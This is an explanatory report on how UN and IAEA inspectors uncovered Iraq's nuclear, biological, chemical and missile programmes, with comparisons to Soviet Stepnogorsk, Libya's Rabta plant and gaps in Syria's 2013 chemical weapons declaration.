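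The inspectors arrived unannounced at a military compound at Falluja, west of Baghdad, on 28 June. The guards again refused entry, but some inspectors climbed a water tower and saw about 100 vehicles leaving through a rear exit. Others drove some 30 kilometres around the compound to catch up with them. Many loads were only partly covered, and several lorries had stalled in the rush. Iraqi security men opened fire, then stopped and searched the inspectors who had photographed the convoy, but they kept their film. Iraq later offered the convoy for inspection but presented a different one, and the inspectors spent two days recording that it carried none of the photographed items.

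The pictures showed that Iraq had a large amount of undeclared equipment and was hiding it from inspectors, which was enough for the Security Council to act on. They did not show that Iraq had enriched any uranium. Dust and debris samples might show this, but laboratories were still analysing them when the IAEA reported on 11 July.

### The July admission

A high-level UN mission to Baghdad failed to get a promise of full disclosure. But the Council was moving towards a deadline and tougher sanctions, and on 7 July Iraq gave way. Its foreign minister wrote that it would be "appropriate to give an account" of what he still called a peaceful nuclear programme, according to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the 2003 war. In the new declaration, Iraq admitted to work on calutrons, centrifuges and chemical enrichment, and revealed nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium it had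 never reported.

Iraqi officials now led inspectors to equipment buried across the desert. The Iraqis had tried to blow up some of the magnets, but the iron was too thick. Inspectors also visited the factories that had made calutron parts and worked out how many each could have produced. The results matched the numbers Iraq had declared, according to an inspection report circulated by the United Nations. This was better evidence that Iraq had declared everything than a count of the recovered machines, because making a second, hidden set would also have required factory capacity.

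Iraq continued to lie about other things. The IAEA's *Rapport sur la quatrième inspection effectuée en Iraq par l'AIEA* (1991) records that Iraq admitted it had meant to deceive the previous team on at least one point. Iraq also denied having any plan to build a weapon, and described Al Atheer, a site south of Baghdad, as a centre for materials research.

### The documents in the car park

Enriched uranium can fuel reactors, so the calutrons did not by themselves prove that Iraq wanted a bomb. In September Kay returned with 45 inspectors to look for the programme's paperwork. Intelligence sources had told them which buildings to search.

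At dawn on 23 September, the inspectors entered a design centre in Baghdad and found reports on an implosion weapon, a bomb in which explosives compress the nuclear core. Iraqi officials seized most of the papers and kept them for about six hours. According to FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, the officials later said they had used the time to remove everything from PC-3's weapon design group. But the inspectors had already secured enough evidence to prove that Al Atheer's real purpose was to develop and produce nuclear weapons.

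The next day the inspectors found PC-3's personnel and purchasing records in offices across the street from hotels where inspection teams had stayed for months. They came out with papers and computer disks under their clothes, and Iraqi forces held them in the car park. Davis and Kay say the stand-off lasted four days. Thorne says three days and nights in his narrative, but his chronology runs from 24 to 28 September, which supports the longer figure. While they waited, the inspectors photographed documents and read some of them to headquarters over the telephone. Iraq protested to the Security Council that the inspectors had exceeded their mandate by copying personal files (United Nations, *Letter dated 24 September 1991 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq*, 1991). Both sides eventually agreed to copy the papers, and about 70,000 pages went to Vienna.

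Iraq admitted on 14 October that it had studied how to build a weapon, and a week later that it had built Al Atheer partly for that purpose. According to an inspection summary circulated by the United Nations, Iraq had co-operated least when the IAEA was making its main discoveries, at Falluja in June and in the car park in September. Obstruction was therefore a useful clue in 1991, though only because inspectors had other evidence about the sites.

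### How close was Iraq to a bomb?

Iraq had made very little enriched uranium. The Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile* lists its declared output as 640 grams at Tuwaitha, enriched on average to 7.2 per cent, and 685 grams at Tarmiya, enriched to 3 per cent. Together these contained less than 70 grams of uranium-235. Davis and Kay give the Tarmiya output as about 600 grams at 4 per cent, but the difference hardly matters because a bomb takes many kilograms of uranium enriched to about 90 per cent.

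Inspectors at first underestimated Iraq's progress at one site and overestimated its possible output at another. In July 1991 the IAEA reported that its first two teams believed Tarmiya had never operated and was six to 18 months from starting. Iraq's declaration then showed that eight separators had been running. In the same report, the agency said Tuwaitha might have produced up to three kilograms of highly enriched uranium, but it later found no sign that Iraq had made more than a few grams of material fit for a weapon.

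Forecasts of what Iraq would have achieved without the war vary more. Davis and Kay estimate that Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for one bomb, and that a completed Tarmiya could have made 15 to 30 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs. The correction circulated by the United Nations gives a lower output, with 70 separators working as planned producing 102 kilograms of uranium a year enriched to 12 per cent, containing 12.2 kilograms of uranium-235. Even with no losses in further enrichment, that would have made about 13 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium.

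Neither calculation describes the plant as it stood. Iraq had begun installing separators in January 1990 at about one a month. At that pace the remaining 62 would have taken another five years, though the 17 being assembled suggest that work was speeding up. By Davis and Kay's figures, one of the working machines was producing no more than about 30 per cent of its intended output. *Iraq's nuclear hide-and-seek*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that there was then no evidence that Iraq would have avoided serious problems in moving to large-scale production. Davis and Kay concede that they do not know whether all 70 machines would have worked, though the engineers they interviewed impressed them. Their estimate of 18 to 30 months is therefore best read as the time Iraq would have needed if most things had gone right.

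Besides the uranium, Iraq needed a workable bomb design. After their visit in October 1991, the IAEA's inspectors judged in a report to the United Nations that Iraq's calculations and experiments had not yet produced one.

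## How did UN inspectors uncover Iraq's biological, chemical and missile programmes?

UNSCOM exposed Iraq's germ weapons programme mainly by comparing what Iraq had bought with what it could explain. Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use, and in July 1995 it admitted that it had produced germ agents for weapons. A defection the next month led to further admissions and a large cache of documents. But Iraq had secretly destroyed many weapons in 1991 without keeping records, so inspectors could never confirm that it had none left.

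### UNSCOM's powers

In October 1991, the Security Council approved a plan that gave UNSCOM and the IAEA the right to enter any site in Iraq at any time, read any document and question anyone, if they judged it necessary for their work. *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (Amorim, 1999) lists these powers in a review of the inspections. Iraq refused to acknowledge the plan for two years, so long-term monitoring with cameras, equipment tags and air samplers began only in 1994.

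UNSCOM had an operating budget of about $20 million a year and no intelligence service of its own. Governments lent it experts at their own expense, Germany provided helicopters and transport aircraft, and the United States provided a U-2 spy plane. By October 1995, according to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), the U-2 had flown 269 missions over Iraq and UNSCOM's Baghdad-based aerial team had flown more than 600.

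Iraq had to give a "full, final and complete disclosure" of its banned programmes, and UNSCOM had to check it. The burden of proof therefore lay with Iraq. In August 1998 Iraq tried to reverse this by insisting that UNSCOM either show that Iraq still had banned weapons or declare it disarmed. UNSCOM refused because Iraq controlled most of the evidence.

The monitoring worked well at sites inspectors already knew about. In 1995, for example, cameras recorded Iraqi staff running missile machinery that UNSCOM had ordered Iraq to destroy. But the cameras could not show what a factory had made before UNSCOM installed them.

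### The weapons Iraq destroyed in secret

In spring 1991 a committee of senior Iraqi officials decided to hand over only some of the country's banned weapons, mostly the older ones, and to hide the biological weapons programme completely. UNSCOM reconstructed this decision in its final report, sent to the Security Council with *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (Türk and van Walsum, 1999). In late June, after nuclear inspectors had photographed equipment that Iraq was hiding, the committee decided that Iraq would itself destroy much of the hidden material.

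The UN's terms required Iraq to destroy its weapons under supervision, but Iraq destroyed weapons in secret. It did not admit this until March 1992, after UNSCOM said it had evidence of undeclared weapons. Iraqi officials later said they had kept no written or visual record of the destruction because they had not expected to have to prove anything.

Iraq also used the destruction to hide other activities. It told UNSCOM that it had destroyed 89 missiles when the true number was 83, and used the six fictitious missiles to disguise missile tests and its efforts to build its own engines. At a site where inspectors were counting the remains of 45 supposedly chemical warheads, Iraqis had planted about 25 nose cones to hide that 25 of the warheads were biological. An officer also hid missile-making equipment at a villa outside Baghdad until March 1992.

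Iraq's destruction of its weapons left inspectors little to count. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies reproduces UNSCOM's figures for "special munitions", meaning bombs, shells and rockets for chemical or germ agents. Iraq declared that it had 127,941 in January 1991, some still empty, and that it had secretly destroyed 29,662. UNSCOM accepted that Iraq had destroyed about 13,660 of those 29,662, though explosions had left too little for an exact count. It could not account for another 15,900 that Iraq said it had melted down, or for about 100 that Iraq said had held germ agents.

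Iraq had destroyed the weapons without witnesses or records, which made even the true parts of its account hard to prove. A block of melted metal, for example, could have been the remains of all the bombs Iraq listed or of only some of them.

### Seventeen tonnes of growth medium

In August 1991, Iraq told the first biological inspection team that it had done only a little research on three kinds of bacteria. It later said that ten people had worked on the project. Inspectors were suspicious of Al Hakam, a remote plant that Iraq said made animal feed, but they had no proof that it had made anything else.

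The Middle East Policy Council dates the first breakthrough to late 1994, when UNSCOM discovered that a purchasing office for Iraq's military industry had imported large amounts of growth medium, a mixture of nutrients in which bacteria multiply. Hospitals use growth medium to identify infections, but in much smaller amounts than germ weapons factories do.

In April 1995, UNSCOM set out a material balance for the medium in another United Nations *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995). The office had imported nearly 39 tonnes in 1988 alone. Iraq said the medium was for hospital laboratories and someone had ordered too much by mistake, but its own figures put hospital use at less than 200 kilograms a year. At that rate, 39 tonnes would have lasted at least 195 years, and the manufacturer guaranteed the medium for only four to five years.

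Other details also contradicted Iraq's explanation:

- **Packaging:** Opened medium spoils quickly, so hospitals normally buy it in packs of up to one kilogram. This medium came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms.
- **Type:** The order left out the kinds of medium that hospitals use most. The kinds it included were suitable for growing anthrax and the bacterium that makes botulinum toxin, a paralysing poison.
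- **Other orders:** The health ministry went on buying its usual small quantities through its own import office. It bought a few kilograms of two media only months after the military office had bought more than two tonnes of the same ones.

Inspectors found about 22 tonnes of the medium still in storage, which left 17 tonnes missing. Iraq said it had sent the missing medium to provincial hospitals, where rioters destroyed it and all the paperwork after the Gulf War. None had gone to places without riots, such as the Baghdad region. No one had resupplied the hospitals that had supposedly lost theirs, although plenty of the same medium was still in good condition. Iraq produced delivery documents, then admitted it had "recreated" them. UNSCOM later established that officials had asked provincial health departments to sign false receipts in 1992.

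The calculation showed that Iraq's explanation was false, but it did not prove that Iraq had made weapons, and UNSCOM had to rely on other evidence to work out what had happened to the medium. Iraq had also bought machines that could fill munitions with germ agents, and a dryer that produced particles too fine for the pesticide it was supposedly meant for. A foreign supplier confirmed that Iraq had tried to order strains of anthrax suited to weapons, which Iraq flatly denied. UNSCOM told the Council that there was a "high risk" that Iraq had bought these things, and partly used them, to make germ agents.

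### The admission of July 1995

Foreign suppliers and governments held records that Iraq could not alter, even though it could forge its own. Wright (1995) reported in February 1995 that Iraq first told UNSCOM it had distributed the growth medium for medical use. When inspectors asked to see the medium or its paperwork, Iraq said the medium had been destroyed. Iraq also contradicted itself about the filling machines. It acknowledged buying them only after UNSCOM showed it evidence, then said that wartime bombing had destroyed them, although it had already told UNSCOM that it had moved all equipment out of the site before the bombing began.

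Iraq also had a reason to start talking because it wanted the Security Council to lift the ban on its oil exports. In late May 1995 Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, offered to address the biological question if UNSCOM declared its chemical and missile investigations closed. UNSCOM's next report did not go that far, but it encouraged Iraq. On 1 July Iraq told Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who chaired UNSCOM, that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme and produced agents on a large scale, but it denied ever putting them into weapons.

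UNSCOM's final report attributes Iraq's admission to its failure to explain the growth medium. The sanctions probably mattered too, because without them Iraq could have left the question unanswered.

### Hussein Kamel and the chicken farm

General Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had run Iraq's banned weapons programmes, left for Jordan on 7 August 1995. Iraq had admitted to its germ weapons programme five weeks earlier, though popular accounts sometimes credit Kamel with exposing it.

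Kamel's departure may have mattered more than anything he told UNSCOM, because Iraq's leaders had to assume he would reveal what they were still hiding. They invited Ekéus back to Baghdad and blamed Kamel for concealing information from UNSCOM and his own government. On 17 August, five days before UNSCOM interviewed Kamel, they admitted that Iraq had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with germ agents.

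As Ekéus prepared to leave on 20 August, he complained publicly that Iraq had not handed over a single document to support its new account. An Iraqi general then asked him to stop at a farm on his way to the airfield, and said it belonged to Kamel. In a locked chicken house, Ekéus and his team found boxes of papers, microfiches, computer disks, videotapes and missile parts. The boxes held well over half a million pages, mostly about the nuclear programme. Iraq had claimed that it destroyed all such documents in 1991.

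UNSCOM doubted that it had received everything. The boxes held no records from the Ministry of Defence or the headquarters of the military industry. Aerial photographs showed that someone had removed several shipping containers from the farm shortly before the visit, and the farm's manager said security officers had seized the place about ten days earlier.

According to UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995), Kamel told Ekéus and two colleagues in Amman on 22 August that Iraq had destroyed all its biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and its missiles, but had kept blueprints and moulds for making missiles. He dismissed as a joke the story that he had hidden documents at his farm.

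UNSCOM had reason to be cautious about Kamel's testimony. He said that Iraq was hiding two Russian missile launchers, but UNSCOM later identified the remains of all ten combat launchers that Iraq had imported. He also remembered no flight tests of chemical warheads, though he allowed that there might have been one. Iraq soon admitted to three. But he seems to have been right on his central claim. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and had probably destroyed its biological weapons by 1992.

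### Missiles, VX and the remaining growth medium

The material balance worked best for missiles. Iraq had imported 819 Soviet Scud missiles and modified more than half of them to fly farther. The supplier gave UNSCOM delivery data and engine serial numbers, so inspectors could check Iraq's account against an independent record. They also dug up and examined the remains of missiles Iraq had secretly destroyed.

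| What happened to the 819 missiles, by Iraq's final account | Number |
|---|---|
| Used before 1980, for example in training | 8 |
| Used in the war with Iran | 516 |
| Used in tests and development | 69 |
| Fired in the 1991 Gulf War | 93 |
| Destroyed under UNSCOM's supervision, July 1991 | 48 |
| Destroyed secretly by Iraq, July and October 1991 | 85 |

UNSCOM identified engines from 83 of the last 85 imported missiles, and so accounted for 817 of the 819 that Iraq had imported. It had less success with missiles built in Iraq, for which it had no supplier's record. It found no remains of seven that Iraq said it had destroyed.

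The accounting for VX, a highly lethal nerve agent, was much weaker. In March 1995 Iraq said it had made only laboratory amounts and had given up in 1988. Documents from the chicken farm then showed the work had continued until December 1990, and UNSCOM concluded that Iraq had produced VX on an industrial scale. Iraq admitted making 65 tonnes of an ingredient used only for VX, enough to make about 90 tonnes of VX. It eventually declared that it had made 3.9 tonnes of VX and had never put any in weapons. But Kamel had said that Iraq put VX in bombs, and laboratories later found traces of broken-down VX on the remains of missile warheads.

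Iraq also had to redo its account of the growth medium. It now said it had used about 13 tonnes of the four main types to make biological agents. But it had calculated this from its own estimates of how much agent it had produced, and it had a production report for only one year, so its consumption and production figures could not be used to check each other. Iraq also said that about 700 kilograms of one type had gone missing, mostly in a theft from a school. UNSCOM had reason to believe the theft never happened, and thought Iraq had chosen the 700-kilogram figure to make the totals match.

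By 1999 the amount of missing growth medium had fallen from 17 tonnes to a minimum of about 2.2 tonnes. Even so, UNSCOM estimated that some of the missing medium could have produced more than three times as much anthrax as Iraq had declared. Accounting for most of the medium could not rule out a dangerous stockpile, because a small remainder can produce a large amount of agent.

### Inspecting the people who hid the weapons

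After the discoveries of 1995, UNSCOM began to investigate who had organised the concealment. It studied aerial photographs, questioned Iraqis who had moved hidden equipment, and tracked vehicles that left nearby sites when inspectors arrived. It concluded that the Special Security Organization directed the concealment and that the Special Republican Guard moved and guarded the material. Both organisations also protected Saddam Hussein.

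From March 1996 inspectors tried to enter sites belonging to these organisations, and Iraq repeatedly delayed them or turned them away. In June 1996 Iraq agreed to give access to all sites, and UNSCOM agreed to respect Iraq's "legitimate" security concerns. According to the Washington Institute, Iraq kept obstructing inspectors, often by calling places they wanted to see "presidential areas".

When inspectors did get in, they often found empty rooms, missing files and wiped computers. They could tell that Iraq was hiding something, but not what. UNSCOM's best find was a document at Iraqi air force headquarters in July 1998. It indicated that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared, so more might have been left in 1991. Iraqi officials took the document from the chief inspector before he could leave with it.

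UNSCOM treated Iraq's continued concealment as a sign that it might still have weapons. Iraqi officials complained that UNSCOM gave no weight to its own failure to find any. Given the Iraq Survey Group's later conclusions, UNSCOM was right that Iraq was still deceiving it, but the deception was poor evidence that weapons remained.

### The spying dispute and the end of inspections

Investigating the security services also made UNSCOM useful to governments that wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The Special Republican Guard both moved hidden equipment and protected him, so information about how it moved the equipment could help an attacker find him.

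In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's operations to listen to Iraqi security communications. American officials acknowledged helping UNSCOM to eavesdrop but said the aim was to find hidden weapons. Scott Ritter, an American who had led many of the concealment inspections, accused Washington of using the operation for its own purposes. According to further reports in March, American agents had, without telling UNSCOM, hidden listening equipment in the system that relayed pictures from its cameras. Richard Butler, who had succeeded Ekéus in 1997, denied allowing any government to use the inspections for spying. Ekéus said in 2002 that the United States had tried to use inspectors to learn about Saddam Hussein's movements.

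Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and these reports gave the charge some support. But Iraq had been deceiving inspectors since April 1991, years before UNSCOM targeted its president's security services, so the reports do not show that it obstructed UNSCOM only out of fear for his safety.

Iraq stopped co-operating with disarmament inspections in August 1998. The inspectors left on 16 December, just before the United States and Britain began four days of air strikes, and Iraq said it would not let them back, according to IPS's *Disarmament Report Gives Push to Monitoring Work* (1999).

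By then UNSCOM had supervised or certified the destruction of more than 88,000 chemical munitions, over 600 tonnes of chemical agents and about 4,000 tonnes of ingredients, according to Amorim. It had also eliminated weapons that the 1991 bombing campaign had missed. Iraq's missile accounts list no imported Scud as lost to bombing, and all 14 of its operational mobile launchers survived the war. Bombing wrecked the germ weapons research centre at Salman Pak, but the much larger plant at Al Hakam kept running until UNSCOM had it demolished in 1996.

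Amorim's panel judged that inspectors had eliminated most of Iraq's banned programmes, and that their recent work seemed to be producing less and less. The panel left the Security Council to decide how much uncertainty was acceptable. Inspectors did not return until November 2002. The United States and Britain used the remaining gaps in Iraq's accounts to argue for the 2003 invasion.

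## How does a civilian factory conceal weapons production?

A visitor can see everything in a factory with dual-use equipment and still not know what the factory is for. UN inspectors first visited Al Hakam, Iraq's main germ weapons plant, in the autumn of 1991. They suspected its purpose from the start, but Iraq insisted until July 1995 that it was an animal feed factory. The Soviet Union hid a weapons plant at Stepnogorsk inside an enterprise that actually made farm products. Libya called its Rabta plant a pharmaceutical works, but outsiders discovered its real purpose through its German suppliers.

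### Why industrial cover works

Vaccine makers, breweries and some pesticide factories grow microbes in fermenters, and many of them dry the product. Chemical weapons need reactors and corrosion-resistant pipes like those in a pesticide works. UNSCOM surveyed Iraqi industry for places that could make chemical weapons, and its report, United Nations (1995), lists sites ranging from fertiliser and petrochemical plants to tanneries and heavy engineering works. UNSCOM inspected 57 chemical sites in 1994. Of the sites it then monitored, only two, both connected with pesticides, could have made banned items. Dual-use equipment alone is therefore weak evidence of weapons production, because most factories that have it are harmless.

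Staff and purchases also have innocent explanations. A microbiologist can work on animal feed or on anthrax, and a company that sells fermenters has no obvious reason to doubt a customer who says he makes feed. According to UNMOVIC, the UN body that replaced UNSCOM, no international agreement controlled trade in dual-use goods in the early 1980s.

By the time Iraq was equipping Al Hakam, some governments had become more careful about exports. In 1988 Iraq ordered a large fermenter from a European company and said it was for animal feed. It gave a nearby petrochemical site as the delivery address, which kept foreign technicians away from Al Hakam. The company's government refused an export licence, so the fermenter never arrived. Iraq equipped the plant mostly from its own civilian industry, taking a production line from a veterinary vaccine laboratory and a smaller fermenter from an experimental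 feed plant. According to UNMOVIC's *The Biological Weapons Programme*, the laboratory's director knew which government research centre was taking the line but not where it ended up. These transfers left no foreign sales record for inspectors to find.

### Al Hakam's changing purpose

Iraq approved the Al Hakam site in March 1988, on land belonging to its military industry about 60 kilometres southwest of Baghdad, and started producing botulinum toxin there in January 1989. No foreign contractor worked on the production lines. According to United Nations (2005), the coalition did not bomb Al Hakam in 1991 because it did not know what the site was.

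After the war, Iraq listed Al Hakam among the sites that had never taken part in weapons work (United Nations, 2003), but its account of what the plant made kept changing. In May 1991 Iraq said the plant was preparing to make vaccines or other microbial products. That autumn it told the first inspectors that the plant worked only on single-cell protein, a feed supplement made from yeast or other microbes, and had begun this work in 1989. Iraq added fertiliser made from bacteria to its account in April 1992 and a bacterial pesticide that December.

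Iraq then built a working business to support the cover story. Al Hakam's staff grew from about 60 in 1991 to 210 at the end of 1995. They collected yeast from brewery waste, fed it to chickens and fish in trials, and developed starter cultures for yoghurt. According to the Middle East Policy Council, the samples shown to inspectors were professionally made, and on the face of it there was no reason to doubt Iraq's account.

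The first inspectors, however, had reported that Al Hakam might have been planned as the next stage of a germ weapons programme, and that the Iraqis could not justify the feed project commercially. The research papers the inspectors received dated from 1980 to 1983 and probably came from the older experimental plant. Rihab Taha, the scientist who had led Iraq's germ weapons team, became Al Hakam's director in 1992.

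### The details that did not fit

Al Hakam produced about 20 tonnes of feed from brewery waste between 1992 and 1994, while Taha put Iraq's needs at 200,000 to 250,000 tonnes a year. Iraq was putting up a building for a much bigger fermenter, but that would have made only about 500 tonnes a year, and meeting the country's needs would have taken at least 400 of them. Richard Spertzel, who led UNSCOM's germ weapons team, said in The Christian Science Monitor's *The inspections maze* that real feed producers scoff at fermenters as small as Al Hakam's. The monthly records Iraq had to supply on the plant contained sums that did not add up.

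Several other features looked odd, though most had a possible innocent explanation:

| What inspectors noticed | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| Buildings stood far apart on a site of 3 by 6 kilometres | An Iraqi scientist said the rules required it after the war with Iran, but the head of the construction company knew of no such law |
| The site had barbed wire, guard towers, camouflage paint and decoy storage bunkers | Iraq expected air attacks in 1990 and may have protected many factories |
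| Lorries had to bring in water and brewery waste | The state already owned the land |
| Staff used fermenters to process brewery waste, when simple tanks would have done | The fermenters were already there |
| The military industry ran the plant, though feed is a matter for the agriculture ministry | State arms companies often make civilian goods as well |

The pesticide was a better cover than the feed. Taha estimated that Iraq needed 800 tonnes of it a year, and the planned production line could have met that demand. Al Hakam already made 40 to 50 tonnes a year and sold most of it to the military industry, which resold it to the agriculture ministry. But farmers disliked the powder, which they had to apply by hand, one plant at a time. In July 1995, a scientist at the research centre that tested each batch found that samples killed fewer than a quarter of the insect larvae. He said he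 never followed up poor results with Al Hakam.

UNSCOM's laboratories found a likely reason. In almost every sample they tested, the bacteria lacked the gene for the poison that kills insects. This does not prove that the factory did not care whether its pesticide worked. UNMOVIC later pointed out that one sample did contain bacteria with the gene, so Iraq may have started with a good strain that lost the gene during production. UNSCOM had not disclosed the result, and did not know whether the Iraqi scientists were aware of the problem.

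The most disputed evidence was the ventilation. Iraq had planned costly filters for the air entering and leaving an animal house, according to FAS's *Al Hakam / Al Hakum*. Such filters make sense for experiments with infectious germs, but a building used only for animal feeding trials would not need them. Iraq said the filters were meant to stop animal diseases from spreading. A potential supplier reported that Iraq had ordered a similar system for a laboratory building. Iraq denied placing that order, and when inspectors asked for the ventilation plans, it said it had lost that page.

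The trade embargo of August 1990 stopped Iraq's order of air filters for Al Hakam, so Iraq installed ordinary air conditioners. In April 1994, an inspection team that visited 30 sites in 19 days concluded that Al Hakam could not be used for germ weapons because it lacked proper containment. The team had assumed that Iraq would protect its workers and neighbours as carefully as a Western laboratory would, but Iraq had already produced thousands of litres of anthrax in sheds with no special containment. The team's report infuriated some of its own members, according to *Saddam's Secrets* (1999) by Tim Trevan, a former UNSCOM official, as summarised in *Iraq and Chemical & Biological Warfare* (Guthrie and Robinson, 2007).

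### What Iraq admitted, and the demolition

Inspectors exposed the cover story by tracing Iraq's purchases, especially growth medium that was unaccounted for. In 1995 Iraq admitted that it had developed the feed project to hide evidence of the weapons programme, save the plant from destruction and keep its production skills. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Iraq disclosed in January 1996 that it had meant to fill munitions at Al Hakam and had assembled bombs there. Several people later told the Iraq Survey Group that the pesticide work had also been cover for the plant's equipment and capability.

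UNMOVIC was less sure about the planned expansion. It thought the new buildings might have been part of the deception, but also that Iraq might have intended to make civilian goods there whenever it did not need weapons. The two purposes are compatible, because making pesticide in peacetime keeps a plant's staff and machines ready to make weapons.

UNSCOM halted all work at Al Hakam in December 1995. In May and June 1996, Iraqi workers demolished the plant while a 20-member UNSCOM team supervised. They removed the water, sewage and electrical systems but left the roads so that inspectors could return and check that nobody was rebuilding (United Nations, 1996).

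UNSCOM agreed not to destroy three industrial chillers because Iraq wanted them for hospitals. Iraq then moved one without the required notice and said it would use the chiller in a factory, so UNSCOM had to put a camera on it.

The site's waste dump held evidence that did not fit the cover story. UNSCOM took samples there in 1996, and in 2003 laboratories found that the anthrax in them matched the strain in bombs that Iraq had buried elsewhere.

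### Stepnogorsk and Rabta

Biopreparat went further than Iraq by attaching one of its wartime reserve plants, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, to an established business. The parent enterprise, Progress, made pesticides and other farm products.

An inspector who audited Progress would have found real goods and customers. Comparing purchases with output would also have been unlikely to expose the reserve plant, because an idle factory uses few raw materials and makes nothing. Its unused capacity and heavy construction were better clues, but Soviet civilian factories often kept spare capacity for wartime. American officials got inside only in 1995, after Kazakhstan became independent. The United States later paid to dismantle the plant, and in 2006 it tore down two former production buildings and built a disease monitoring station, according to NTI's *Joint Stock Company Biomedpreparat Engineering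 Center*.

Rabta, south of Tripoli, was much less isolated from foreigners. American satellites spotted a large construction site there in the early 1980s, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Libya Has Trouble Building the Most Deadly Weapons*. Libya said the complex, called Pharma 150, would make medicines. Surface-to-air missiles defended it, which is unusual for a medicine factory, but Libya's government had reason to fear another raid after American aircraft bombed the country in 1986.

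Libya could not build the Rabta plant by itself, so it relied on companies from about a dozen countries, led by the West German firm Imhausen-Chemie. The Trench's *Proliferation Imhausen Rabta affair* (2018) examines the supply link from Imhausen through a company in Antwerp to Rabta. The West German government at first denied that its citizens were involved, despite American and Israeli evidence. Police arrested Imhausen's owner in May 1989, according to JTA's *German Industrialist Charged on Poison Gas Export to Libya*. A declassified US document published by GulfLINK (1996) says most Western governments came to accept the American view that Rabta was mainly a weapons plant. Satellites had found the building, but the suppliers' dealings gave investigators evidence they could test in court about what it was for.

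On 14 March 1990 Libya announced that a fire had destroyed the plant. The Roanoke Times' *Libyan Plant Disabled* (1990) reports that American officials initially believed the damage was severe and said the plant could no longer function. An unknown Libyan opposition group claimed responsibility, and Libya blamed West Germany. NTI's *Libya Chemical Facilities* reports that American and French satellite photographs then showed so little damage that many observers concluded the fire was a hoax. An Italian official thought Libya had started the fire to ward off an attack. The minor damage does not prove this, since accidental fires can also be small, but Libya had exaggerated the damage and stood to gain if other governments believed the plant was gone.

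Libya gave up its chemical weapons in 2003 and then declared that it had made more than 20 tonnes of mustard gas. In March 1990, American and German intelligence sources had estimated about 30 tons, which was too high but roughly right.

### A commercial-sense test

An inspector can ask whether a suspect factory makes commercial sense, whether its output matches its supplies, and whether its security and layout suit its stated product. Al Hakam looked suspicious on all three counts from the first visit, but inspectors needed almost four years and evidence from outside the plant to prove its real purpose. These questions are good for choosing which factories to investigate, but they cannot prove that a factory makes weapons.

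Poor economics is the weakest clue. Iraq's plan to make feed from petroleum products looked suspicious because most producers elsewhere had given this up by the early 1990s. But Iraq had approved its experimental feed plant in 1975, long before it produced germ weapons on a large scale, so it had been willing to try this unpromising business for its own sake. A country under sanctions may also want to make its own feed at almost any price.

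Sanctions could also explain much of the low output. The breweries that supplied Al Hakam had cut production to a quarter of its earlier level, and the plant's dryer could not run every day for lack of spare parts. Many Iraqi factories that made no weapons must have had similar problems. An inspector who treated every idle, loss-making state factory as a weapons plant would make many false accusations, and governments may act on them. In 1998 the United States destroyed al-Shifa, a medicine factory in Sudan, on evidence that later looked weak.

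Spending that a plant's civilian purpose can't explain is stronger evidence of weapons production than waste or neglect. Bad management can explain why a feed plant makes hardly any feed, but not why its owners ordered expensive air filters or built decoys for its cold stores. False paperwork is also some evidence. Iraq gave the fermenter's supplier a falsified certificate of where the equipment would be used, which a feed company would not normally need to do.

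A weapons plant can also pass the test of whether its buildings and equipment fit its stated product. Foreign contractors began building a foot-and-mouth vaccine factory at Al Dora, near Baghdad, in 1977. Its elaborate air-handling system suited work with a virus that spreads easily among livestock. Iraq put the factory under Al Hakam's management in September 1990 and used it to make botulinum toxin. The inspectors who cleared Al Hakam in April 1994 cleared Al Dora too. Al Dora still looked like a vaccine factory, and the best clues to its new use were in the records of who had taken it over and which staff had moved there.

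## What did Syria leave out of its 2013 chemical weapons declaration?

Syria left out at least one production plant, an ingredient for nerve agents, and dozens of bombs and rockets, and it may have left out much more. The OPCW began to doubt the declaration in 2014, and later chemical attacks showed that the doubts were justified. But inspectors did not find the undeclared bombs and rockets until May 2026, about 17 months after Bashar al-Assad's government fell.

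### The stockpile Syria declared

In August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus, and killed roughly 1,400 people, according to Flatoff. Western governments blamed Assad's forces, but Syria denied responsibility. After the United States threatened air strikes, it and Russia, Assad's main ally, pressed Syria to give up its chemical weapons.

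Before joining the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September 2013, Syria had told a Security Council committee that it had no chemical weapons, according to the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Sixty-Sixth Meeting of the Executive Council* (2024). Soon after joining, it declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients, the product of more than 40 years of work. A joint OPCW-United Nations mission had removed the declared weapons from the country by September 2014, and other states destroyed them. The OPCW also verified the destruction of all 27 production plants that Syria had declared.

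Removing that much poison during a civil war was a large achievement, but it tested the declaration's correctness and not its completeness.

### The list of open questions

In 2014 the OPCW set up a Declaration Assessment Team to look for gaps in Syria's declaration. The team interviewed Syrians who had worked on the programme, took samples, and compared its findings with the declaration. In early 2015, for example, laboratories found traces of chemicals linked to sarin and VX in samples from a military research site where Syria had declared no such work. Syria repeatedly amended its declaration in response to the team's questions, but its answers often left them unresolved.

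The team kept a running list of unresolved issues. A United Nations summary of a 2024 Security Council meeting lists 24 issues opened since 2014, of which 17 were still open. By June 2025 the team had opened 26, of which 19 were still open, according to the United Nations record of a later meeting. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) gives the same figures for May 2026. The number of resolved issues therefore stayed at seven, while the team added two new issues.

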